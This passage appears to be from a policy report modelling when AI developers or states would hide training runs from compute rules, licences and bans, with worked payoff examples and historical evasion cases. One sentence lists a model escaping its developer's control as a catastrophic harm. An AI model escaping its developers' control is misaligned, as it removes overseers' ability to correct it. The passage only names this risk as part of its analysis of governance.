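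These ratios depend on two assumptions. Rahman thinks the adjustment for model quality is too harsh on some runs, and without it the $31 million model would match the best legal one under a 10^25 cap instead of falling short. More importantly, the costs are for a developer that must keep every site below the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Larger sites would make big secret runs much cheaper. The sponsors' outline of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't mention a chip register, so a secret developer might do much better under its 10^25 threshold than the middle column shows.

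A low cap also means that many more organisations could break it. Few could spend $3.8 billion unnoticed, but many could spend $6 million. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 H100s to one that a well-funded university laboratory might own. Inspectors would have to watch all these organisations, although most would have little reason to break the rules while good existing models remained legal.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be catastrophic. They also want to act before such a model exists, because once one does, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A lower cap creates more reason to cheat, but the best new model is still likely to be weaker than it would be under a higher cap. An evader with $3.8 billion could reach an adjusted size of about 2 × 10^25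 FLOP under a cap of 10^24, whereas a cap of 10^26 would let every developer lawfully train a model with nearly five times as much.

The benefit shrinks as training methods improve. Grok 4's training run was about 24 times the adjusted size of the $3.8 billion secret run. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a secret run at that price would match Grok 4 in about three years, provided the developer could obtain the new methods. At the 50% annual improvement Rahman assumes under the treaty, it would take nearly eight years. A single discovery can also shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold.

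## Do licences and compulsory waits work like reporting rules or like bans?

Reporting rules let a developer go ahead with its training run once it files a report, and bans don't let it go ahead at all, but a developer that applies for a licence doesn't know whether it can until the authority decides. Its reason to hide the run depends on how likely a refusal is and how much the wait would harm the developer.

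### How likely a refusal has to be

Let q be the probability that the authority refuses the run, d the share of the model's value that is lost to delay, and a the cost of applying, including the value of any secrets in the application. A developer that wins approval carries out its run of X FLOP late. One that doesn't falls back on its best legal run, of B FLOP. If the decision comes before the run, the options are worth:

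- Obey: (1 − q)[(1 − d)V(X) − cX] + q[V(B) − cB] − a
- Evade: W(X) − kcX − pL

With q and d at zero, obeying is worth V(X) − cX − a, which is the payoff under a reporting rule with a as the compliance cost. With q at one, it is worth V(B) − cB − a, the payoff under a prohibition minus a wasted application. In between, stealth starts to pay when q rises above

**q\* = [(1 − d)V(X) − cX − a − E] / [(1 − d)V(X) − cX − (V(B) − cB)]**

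where E is the value of evading. The top of the fraction is how much better the developer does with an approved application than with a secret run. The bottom is what a refusal costs it.

In the invented example, the open run earns $7 billion after costs, the best legal alternative earns $1.8 billion, and a secret run earns $4 billion after the expected penalty. If applying costs $100 million and the authority decides at once, q\* is 2.9/5.2, or 56%. The table adds delay, and a case where the authority decides only after the developer has paid for the run and then forbids all use of the model.

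| Value lost to delay | Break-even refusal rate, decision before the run | Break-even refusal rate, decision after the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 47% |
| 10% | 48% | 39% |
| 25% | 28% | 21% |

Once delay takes more than about 36% of the value, stealth pays in this example even if approval is certain.

A more valuable model lowers the break-even refusal rate. If the model were worth $16 billion and secrecy did no damage, the numerator would still be $2.9 billion, but a refusal would cost $13.2 billion, so a secret run would be more profitable than applying if the chance of refusal were above 22%. But secrecy usually does some damage. If it took 40% of the $8 billion model's value, a secret run would earn only $800 million, and the developer would do better to apply even if it was sure to be refused.

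The developer can also apply first and hide only if the authority refuses. If applying didn't make discovery more likely, this would beat immediate stealth at any refusal rate below 97%. But after refusing a run, the authority would know which developer to watch. If that raised the chance of discovery from 40% to 80%, hiding after a refusal would earn $2 billion, barely more than the $1.8 billion from obeying, and applying first would beat immediate stealth only at refusal rates below about 58%. If the chance of discovery rose above 84%, the developer would obey the refusal.

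### What the current American proposals would restrict

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill in the U.S. Congress, resembles a licensing law but is not yet one. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, introduced it in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would apply to developers as soon as they take steps to start such a training run. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't cooperate could not release its system outside the company. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

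The department could not refuse a system that did badly in its tests. It would give the developer a report, and within 360 days of the law's passage it would have to send Congress a plan that includes recommendations on licensing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it will turn into active regulation. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill has two cosponsors, and the last recorded action was its referral to a Senate committee the day it was introduced.

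As the bill stands, q is zero, and the compliance cost is unusually high because the developer may have to give the government the model's weights. Even so, hiding a run would rarely make sense. In Rahman's simulations, the stealth premium for a run of 10^26 FLOP is about $3.7 billion, roughly equal to ten years of the minimum fine. For an $8 billion model, the expected cost of handing over the weights would exceed that premium only if doing so had more than a 46% chance of destroying the model's entire value.

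Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause but has proposed something closer to a licence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, and Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

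Amodei also wants a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI systems from designing their own successors without human understanding. During the wait, the company could still train other models and release and sell the new one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that safety and security staff can also use the new model in the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying voluntarily.

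A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 is much milder. It covers anyone who has started to train a model using 10^25 operations or more, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days. The draft leaves the penalties blank, so nobody can yet calculate pL under it.

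The court would need to find a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

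| Proposed rule | What it could stop or delay | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Release by a developer that doesn't cooperate with federal testing | Train the system and use it internally, if it cooperates |
| Amodei's power to block | Training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks | Work on other models |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger new model to improve later frontier models | Train, release and sell models |
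| Anthropic's circulated bill | Release or use of a model that a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Everything, until the court acts |

### Refusing release and refusing training

A power to block releases gives a developer little reason to hide a training run, however often the authority uses it, because a secret developer can't openly sell its model either. Suppose secrecy removes 40% of the model's $8 billion value, leaving $4.8 billion from internal use. A developer that trained openly and was certain to be denied a release would still get that $4.8 billion, and would earn $3.7 billion after paying for the run and the application. The secret developer would earn $800 million from the same model. Hiding could pay only if the secret developer had another advantage, such as customers abroad whom the authority couldn't trace.

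Even if Congress turned S. 2938 into a real licence for releases, the bill would still be close to a reporting rule. Amodei's power to block training and internal use is different because it could take away everything the developer wanted from the model. MIRI's draft treaty, which requires approval for mid-sized runs before they start, has the same effect on a developer that expects a refusal.

A developer can break the waiting period without a hidden data centre, because it already has the model and the chips and only has to use them for forbidden research. The stealth premium is therefore close to zero, and deterrence depends on the expected penalty. If cheating gained a developer three months' lead worth $100 million a month, and the authority had a 40% chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $750 million. With an 80% chance, the threshold would fall to $375 million. Evaluators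 inside the company would improve the odds of detection more than satellite images of data centres would.

Developers might also find lawful ways to avoid the wait. The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. If the law exempted safety work, a company might also describe capability research as safety research, since the two often overlap.

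### What a delay costs

A simple way to estimate d is to divide the length of the delay by the time a model stays competitive. This assumes the model earns money at a constant rate until newer models replace it on a fixed date.

| Delay to release | Share of value lost if a model stays competitive for a year | Share lost if it stays competitive for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 8% |
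| Six weeks | 12% | 23% |
| 60 days | 16% | 33% |
| 90 days | 25% | 49% |

By this measure, a 90-day wait before release would push the developer in the example past the 36% limit if models went out of date in six months. But the example leaves out how slow secret runs are. In Rahman's simulations, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP takes six months even with $441 million of hardware, so a developer would be unlikely to use one to avoid a 90-day wait, since it would finish later than the approved run.

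Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the same delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working while the run waits, so a delay can shrink the company's lead without slowing the field much.

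The waiting period, by contrast, slows research but leaves sales alone. Lifland's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they are based on the assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement, which lengthens the estimated delays. The 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

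Lifland and Häggström both want a longer wait. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14-day waits for six generations of models would give humanity only 84 more days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. We would expect that reluctance, because a company that waits alone falls behind all its rivals, while a wait that binds every company leaves their order unchanged.

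A compulsory wait also leaves more to gain by cheating, since a company that evades it gets ahead of rivals that comply. A longer wait raises that gain, so deterring evasion requires a higher chance of discovery or a larger penalty. Foreign companies would not have to wait. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a 90-day release delay would use up between a quarter and half of a lead that size.

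### Criteria, confidentiality and appeals

Clear criteria, which are often the first thing developers ask for, have a mixed effect on evasion. Suppose an authority refuses 30% of applications. If nobody can predict which, every developer in the example applies, because 30% is below the break-even rate of 56%. If everyone can predict the decisions perfectly, 70% of developers effectively face a reporting rule and the other 30% face a ban. Clear criteria reduce evasion only if the developers who would be refused can change their plans to pass, for example by adding safeguards. A published security standard is therefore more useful than a secret one, or than a published limit on ability that a developer can meet only by building a worse model.

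Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that anyone can avoid contested decisions, because the science of measuring AI risks is so immature.

Anthropic has itself experienced an unpredictable refusal. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that a competitor's model had the same flaw.

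The order came after Anthropic had trained, tested and launched the models, when a refusal is most expensive. Every developer that sells a model openly now has to plan for a similar order, whether or not Congress creates a licence. Still, Anthropic obeyed the order even though it thought it was mistaken. It could hardly have hidden models with so many users, so its compliance shows more about how companies handle public models than about how they would handle a planned training run.

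The risk of leaks raises a, the cost of applying, because an application describes a run before it happens, when a leak would help rivals most. S. 2938 provides for classified testing but has no clause protecting trade secrets in the material developers hand over. Embedded evaluators would see even more, which raises the cost of obeying. But they also make it much harder for the company to conceal anything, so they probably reduce evasion overall.

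A right of appeal can make applying to a strict authority more profitable than stealth. In the example, a 60% refusal rate makes applying worth $3.78 billion, slightly less than the $4 billion from stealth. If a court overturned a quarter of the refusals, and the delay reduced the value of the successful appellants' models by 25%, applying would be worth $4.26 billion. The developer would then apply, even though the authority would probably refuse at first.

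Anthropic's bill goes further by requiring a court to decide before a model is blocked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and replies that a government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue later, because some mistakes would be permanent. Blocking first need not lead developers to conceal their work if the court then acts quickly. For an $8 billion model that stays competitive for a year, a 45-day suspension costs about $1 billion, so a 5% chance of one has an expected cost of $50 million, compared with $1 billion for concealment in the example.

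According to Stanciuc, the draft would also stop any other agency from suspending a model. Cimino says it would not replace national security powers or export controls, and the government used export controls in June. If Cimino is right, the draft would leave in place the kind of refusal that developers find hardest to predict.

### Who applies and who hides

Established companies have good reasons to stay inside a licensing system. They have customers who want to buy openly, lawful businesses to lose, and existing models to fall back on. Applying also leaves them free to decide what to do if they are refused. A licence could attract more applicants if it protected them from lawsuits, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Without that protection,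 the incentive to obey would have to come from market access and the penalty for evasion.

Newcomers have more reason to evade a licensing rule. In the example, a developer with only $2 billion in assets can't pay the full $5 billion penalty, so a secret run is worth $5.2 billion to it instead of $4 billion. It would start to prefer the secret run at a refusal rate of 33%. A newcomer may also be refused more often than its established rivals if they have shaped the criteria around their own practices. Suppose an authority refuses nine established companies 5% of the time and one newcomer 70% of the time. The average refusal rate is under 12%, which looks like a mild licence, but the rule is close to a ban for the newcomer.

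This worry applies to Amodei's proposals because he runs one of the companies that would have to obey them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their chilly reception outside Anthropic. The proposals may still get further in 2027, because Democrats will take control of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

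The proposals only partly fit the charge of capture. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most newcomers would not need a licence until they had grown. Anthropic's draft bill also has a $500 million revenue test. Critics of the bill mostly fear that it is too lenient. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. An evaluator that never objects brings q close to zero for everyone. This removes the temptation to hide a run, but also most of the protection that a licence is supposed to provide.

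## Do companies and states face the same incentives?

Companies, governments and private groups weigh the same factors when deciding whether to hide a training run, but these factors differ greatly in size for each. A company earns most of a model's value by selling access to it, so secrecy costs it revenue. A government can use a model without selling it and can afford almost any hidden run. A small group with strong beliefs may want a forbidden model more than either but be unable to pay for it.

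### Three kinds of evader

A large company needs customers, investors and staff, and a secret model causes trouble with all of them. The company can't advertise the model to customers. If it is publicly traded, it has to keep the spending out of its audited accounts. Its engineers risk prison by staying and can easily find work elsewhere.

A state avoids most of these problems. Its armed forces and intelligence services can use a model internally, so secrecy may hardly reduce the model's value. It can also promise its staff that no court at home will convict them, so it needn't pay them extra for risking prison. In an earlier example, that extra pay raised k from about 3 to 13. A state can also afford larger runs. Rahman's simulated secret run of 10^26 FLOP needs $3.8 billion of hardware. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the cost of the world's armed forces in 2016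 at $2.7 trillion, about 700 times as much.

No court can fine or dissolve a state that breaks a treaty. The state's loss, L, consists of sanctions, possibly an attack, and the end of the agreement, after which its rivals start training again. The size of that last loss depends on how much the state valued the agreement, and it would be small for a government that never thought AI was dangerous.

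Members of a small group may think their model would save the world. Fines they can't pay don't deter them, and prison may not either. They are also less likely to inform on each other. If ten people each have a 0.1% chance of reporting the project, there is a 1% chance that anyone will, compared with 63% for 100 employees with a 1% chance each. But $6.3 million of hidden hardware would buy only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of adjusted compute. That is less than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, which is free to download, so the group would probably get a better model by obeying the law. This limit on what small groups can gain by evading the rules will weaken as training methods improve.

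The next table applies the condition for evading a ban to a run of 10^26 FLOP. The cost of the run comes from Rahman, and the other figures are invented. The company could sell the model for $8 billion if it were legal, but secrecy would cut that by 60%. The state values the model at $20 billion, whether or not it is secret. The company and the state each have a legal alternative worth $2 billion. If they evade the ban, each has a 40% chance of being caught, which would cost it $10 billion. The group would value the model at $100 billion but has only $10 million.

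| Evader | Extra value of the secret model | Cost of the secret run | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $1.2 billion | $3.8 billion | $4 billion | Loses $6.6 billion |
| State | $18 billion | $3.8 billion | $4 billion | Gains $10.2 billion |
| Small group | $98 billion | $3.8 billion | At most a few million dollars | Can't afford the run |

The company would lose money even if nobody was looking for the run. The loss from being caught would have to rise from $10 billion to more than $35 billion to deter the state.

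Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges controls built into chips by different standards for private evaders and states. For companies and private groups, Ansari thinks it is enough to make cheating more expensive than obeying. No control is certain to stop a state, so the aim there is to make sure that tampering leaves evidence.

A company can also face the same incentives as a state if its government quietly wants it to succeed. Under MIRI's draft treaty, each country polices its own territory, so such a company would have little to fear from prosecutors at home.

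### Military and security exemptions

Governments often don't need to evade today's AI laws, because the laws don't apply to them. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI doesn't cover national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security. California and New York have no general power to regulate the federal government's work.

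These exemptions don't matter much for a reporting rule meant to inform the public about commercial models, but they would matter a great deal for a ban, because the runs a state most wants would continue lawfully and its rivals would know it. Companies might also move forbidden work into defence contracts, which would be lawful avoidance rather than evasion. The AI Act limits this option, since a military system that later serves civilian customers loses its exemption.

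### When the rival may be cheating too

Between rival states, the value of a secret model depends on whether the other side is still training, whereas so far we have treated it as fixed. In the table below, two equal states have agreed either to disclose their large training runs or to stop them. Each number is what the state in the left-hand column gets, on a scale where an open race is worth 1.

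| What the state does | If the rival obeys | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses its runs | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hides its runs | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Obeys a ban | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Secretly breaks a ban | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The disclosure figures are invented. Disclosing lowers a state's payoff by 0.05, and hiding lowers it by 0.2. A state that hides while its rival discloses gains a lead worth 0.1, and the rival loses the same amount. The lead is small because the rival keeps training at full speed. Disclosing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other.

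The figures for the ban come from *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a state's survival is worth 1 and control of advanced AI is worth 4. The two states split control equally unless only one advances, in which case that state gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10% if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each state loses 0.8 by advancing or 0.2 by pausing. If both obey the ban and pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A lone cheater gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. No evidence supports the values of survival and control, so only the pattern is informative.

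If neither state can detect cheating, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaking the ban whatever its rival does, so both cheat and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would have got 2.5 by complying.

Detection can change the outcome. If the rival discovers the secret run in time, it resumes training, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a probability q of timely discovery, cheating is worth

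3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q,

which falls below 2.5 once q exceeds 32%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, likewise concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still allow states to cooperate. At 32%, though, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The calculation also assumes that the state trusts its rival to obey. Suppose it thinks there is a probability b that the rival is already cheating. If it obeys a ban that the rival is breaking, it discovers this in time with probability q and gets 1.0, or doesn't and gets 0.6. If it cheats as well, it gets 1.0 for certain. Leaving aside the cost of inspections, obeying is the better choice only if

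(1 − b)(2.2q − 0.7) > b × 0.4(1 − q).

The left side is what the state loses by cheating while its rival complies, and the right side is what it loses by complying while its rival cheats, each weighted by the probability that the rival acts that way.

| Chance of discovering a secret run in time | Highest suspicion of the rival at which a state still obeys |
|---|---|
| 35% | 21% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 90% |
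| 90% | 97% |

With a 35% chance of discovery, two states that would both rather keep the ban will break it if each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is cheating. Such suspicion is likely, since Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Raising the chance of discovery from 35% to 50% increases the expected loss from cheating while the other state complies from 0.07 to 0.4, so the ban can survive more than three times as much suspicion.

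A ban may also get harder to maintain over time. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a state that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret if it cheats at the start of a pause. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months because both countries have kept adding chips, so its rival has less time to notice and respond. After about 19 months, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's value to either side. If the state that is behind had as much computing power as its rival, it could catch up in 4.4 months by cheating at the start, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring.

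These dates assume that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. That seems too fast under a treaty that forbids the runs most of those chips would be used for. Rahman expects spending on AI to grow only 3% a year under MIRI's treaty, which would make the dates much later.

### Why a state may hide even a lawful run

In the disclosure game, a state stops disclosing once its cost of disclosure exceeds 0.1. That cost can include a greater danger of attack, whereas a company's equivalent cost is mostly staff time.

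Coe and Vaynman think this danger is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors who can go wherever they like could confirm that a government isn't cheating, but they would also learn where its permitted weapons are, how good they are and how to destroy them. An agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to arm itself. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both requirements. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

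Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem looks common, but this doesn't show that an agreement on AI would fail because of it.

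A report that gives only a run's total FLOP would reveal little of military use. But a rival has no reason to believe the figure without checking it, and checking means learning where the data centres are and getting inspectors close to the models. Suppose a state has $200 billion of data centres, and opening them to inspection makes their destruction two percentage points more likely. The expected loss is $4 billion, slightly more than the extra $3.7 billion it would cost to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the state might hide the run even if the agreement allowed it.

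AI data centres have some of the features that make inspection tolerable. Large ones are few and easy to see from outside, and in the United States private companies own most of them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them, so the United States might reveal less than China by opening its data centres. But AI chips serve civilians and soldiers equally well, and Coe and Vaynman expect such capabilities to need more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their treaty. A milder form of disclosure, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, would be easier to accept because it wouldn't require anyone to open a data centre. Amodei praises the White House's steps towards such a hotline with China.

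### The dispute over a halt

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was slightly more open to agreements. In it, he wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter in 2024, calling an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that disagrees with him).

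Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a country that cheated alone would gain nothing worth having if superintelligence endangered even the country that built it. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments to stop, and that tracking AI chips can give each side enough assurance that the other is complying.

In this game, the incentive to cheat depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose Amodei is right that good choices can make the risk very small, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% whatever the two states do. A ban is then worth only 0.6 more to each state than a race, instead of 1.5, and the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 69%. If instead a lone secret advance has more than a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe, while a joint pause still has a 10% chance, cheating is worth less than obeying. A state that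 trusts its rival to obey would then obey without inspections. A 10% risk might persuade governments to sign a treaty, but in this game they would still be tempted to cheat on it.

In this game, a catastrophe only wipes out what a state had to gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In that paper's model, two states choose openly between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the case where small differences in capability matter a lot. It shows how bad losing control must be for a state to pause, in multiples of the value of winning safely.

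| The state's position | Cost at which it pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival, and the winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal to its rival, and the loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Ahead, with a 90% chance of winning an even contest | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Behind, with a 10% chance of winning an even contest | 3.7 | 16.8 |

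A government that considers extinction many times worse than losing the race would pause in most of these cases. If two governments are equally advanced and both consider extinction 5 times as bad as losing, each pauses only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. If both consider it twice as bad and one is far ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, the international summits on AI safety and President Biden's executive order. But that order is no longer in force, and opinion polls are weak evidence of what a government would do in secret.

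The second row of the table covers the value of being first, which is also disputed. If the loser of a race keeps part of the prize, a pause is easier to sustain. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and Anthropic says in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a small lead in models would become military domination. Military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances.

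Fear of catastrophe can also make a ban harder to enforce. Inspections deter cheating in the game because the honest state would resume training if it discovered a secret run. In one scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the risk of catastrophe is 80%, so the honest state would do better to stay paused and let the cheater go ahead. A rival that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery. The threat to resume training would become believable again only after about six months of joint safety research had made a race less deadly. The sanctions and attacks in Scher and colleagues' treaty don't require the honest state to join a race it thinks would be fatal, though attacking a nuclear power also risks catastrophe.

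Even people who want a global halt disagree about whether anyone should stop first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause but opposes stopping alone while others race on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop on condition that others follow, and start again if they don't.

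Alexander and Irving write mostly about companies, but the payoffs in the ban game give a rough idea of the stakes for states. A state that stops for good while its rival races gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. If the rival follows and keeps its word, the state that stopped first gets 2.5. Stopping for good is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above 21%. If a failed trial pause loses the state only a tenth as much, a 3% chance is enough.

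## What happened when other disclosure rules and bans were evaded?

Compute rules are too new to test the two conditions for evasion, but people have long broken other disclosure rules and bans. Researchers have estimated how much income Danes hide from the tax authority, how companies respond to merger notices and how many American gun owners refuse to register. They have also measured evasion of bans on alcohol and an ozone-destroying gas, and reconstructed the history of a secret Soviet weapons programme. The table describes each case in terms of the conditions. Its second column shows the compliance cost, r, for the three disclosure rules, and what an evader gains over the best legal alternative for the three bans.

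| Rule | Cost of obeying | Extra cost of hiding (k) | Chance of discovery (p) | Loss if caught (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish income tax | The tax itself | None (k is about 1) | Near certain for wages, low for other income | The tax plus a fine |
| US merger notices | A wait, and possible objections to the deal | Very high, because a merged company trades openly | High | More than $50,000 a day |
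| Gun registration in Connecticut and New York | A short form, and fear of confiscation | None | Very low | A criminal record, in theory |
| US Prohibition | Alcohol, and the profits from selling it | High at first | Low for any one sale | At first, up to $1,000 or six months in jail |
| Ban on CFC-11 | Cheaper and better foam | Very little | Close to zero until 2018 | Closure of the plant |
| Ban on biological weapons | A weapon that rivals had given up | Low for a state | Low | Little more than embarrassment |

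### Income that someone else reports

The requirement to file a tax return is a disclosure rule with a large r, because anyone who reports income has to pay tax on it. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2011). Auditors thoroughly checked a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they had a 50% chance of being audited and others that they would certainly be audited.

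Danish employers, banks and pension funds report about 95% of all income directly to the tax authority. Auditors found that people had hidden less than 1% of this income, but roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported, such as profits from self-employment.

The reporting condition predicts this difference. Leaving income off a return costs nothing, so k is 1 and evasion pays if r is greater than pL. If people who are caught pay the tax they owe plus a fine of the same amount, L is twice r, and evasion pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. For wages the chance is close to 100%, because a computer compares the return with the employer's figure. For other income, discovery depends on an audit, and most people are never audited.

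The letters help to show that honesty alone does not explain why wage earners evade less than the self-employed. They changed only how likely an audit seemed, and recipients then reported more of the income that only they could report. Recipients did not report more of the income that employers and banks had already declared, because they had hardly been hiding any.

The condition explains less well why people declared the other 60% of their self-reported income. If the chance of an audit was far below 50%, a taxpayer who cared only about money would have declared almost none of it. Auditors miss some hidden income, so the share they hid was probably higher than 40%. Some taxpayers may also have overestimated the risk, and others were presumably honest.

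### What companies fear from a merger notice

American law requires companies to notify the government before a large merger. This doesn't change which mergers are legal, but it gives the authorities time to object. Before Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, competitors sometimes merged quietly and combined their assets before the government found out, which made them almost impossible to separate.

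In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the threshold for disclosing a deal from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared how newly exempt deals changed after 2001 with how other deals changed over the same period. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to the reduced scrutiny.

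The form can't explain this, since it is equally tedious for companies that don't compete with each other. Competitors wanted to avoid an official who might object to the deal, even if the objection wouldn't end it. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, notes that companies restructure most challenged mergers instead of abandoning them. So a notice can have a large r even if the authority rarely blocks a merger, and a compute report would too if developers expected the authority to demand changes to their models.

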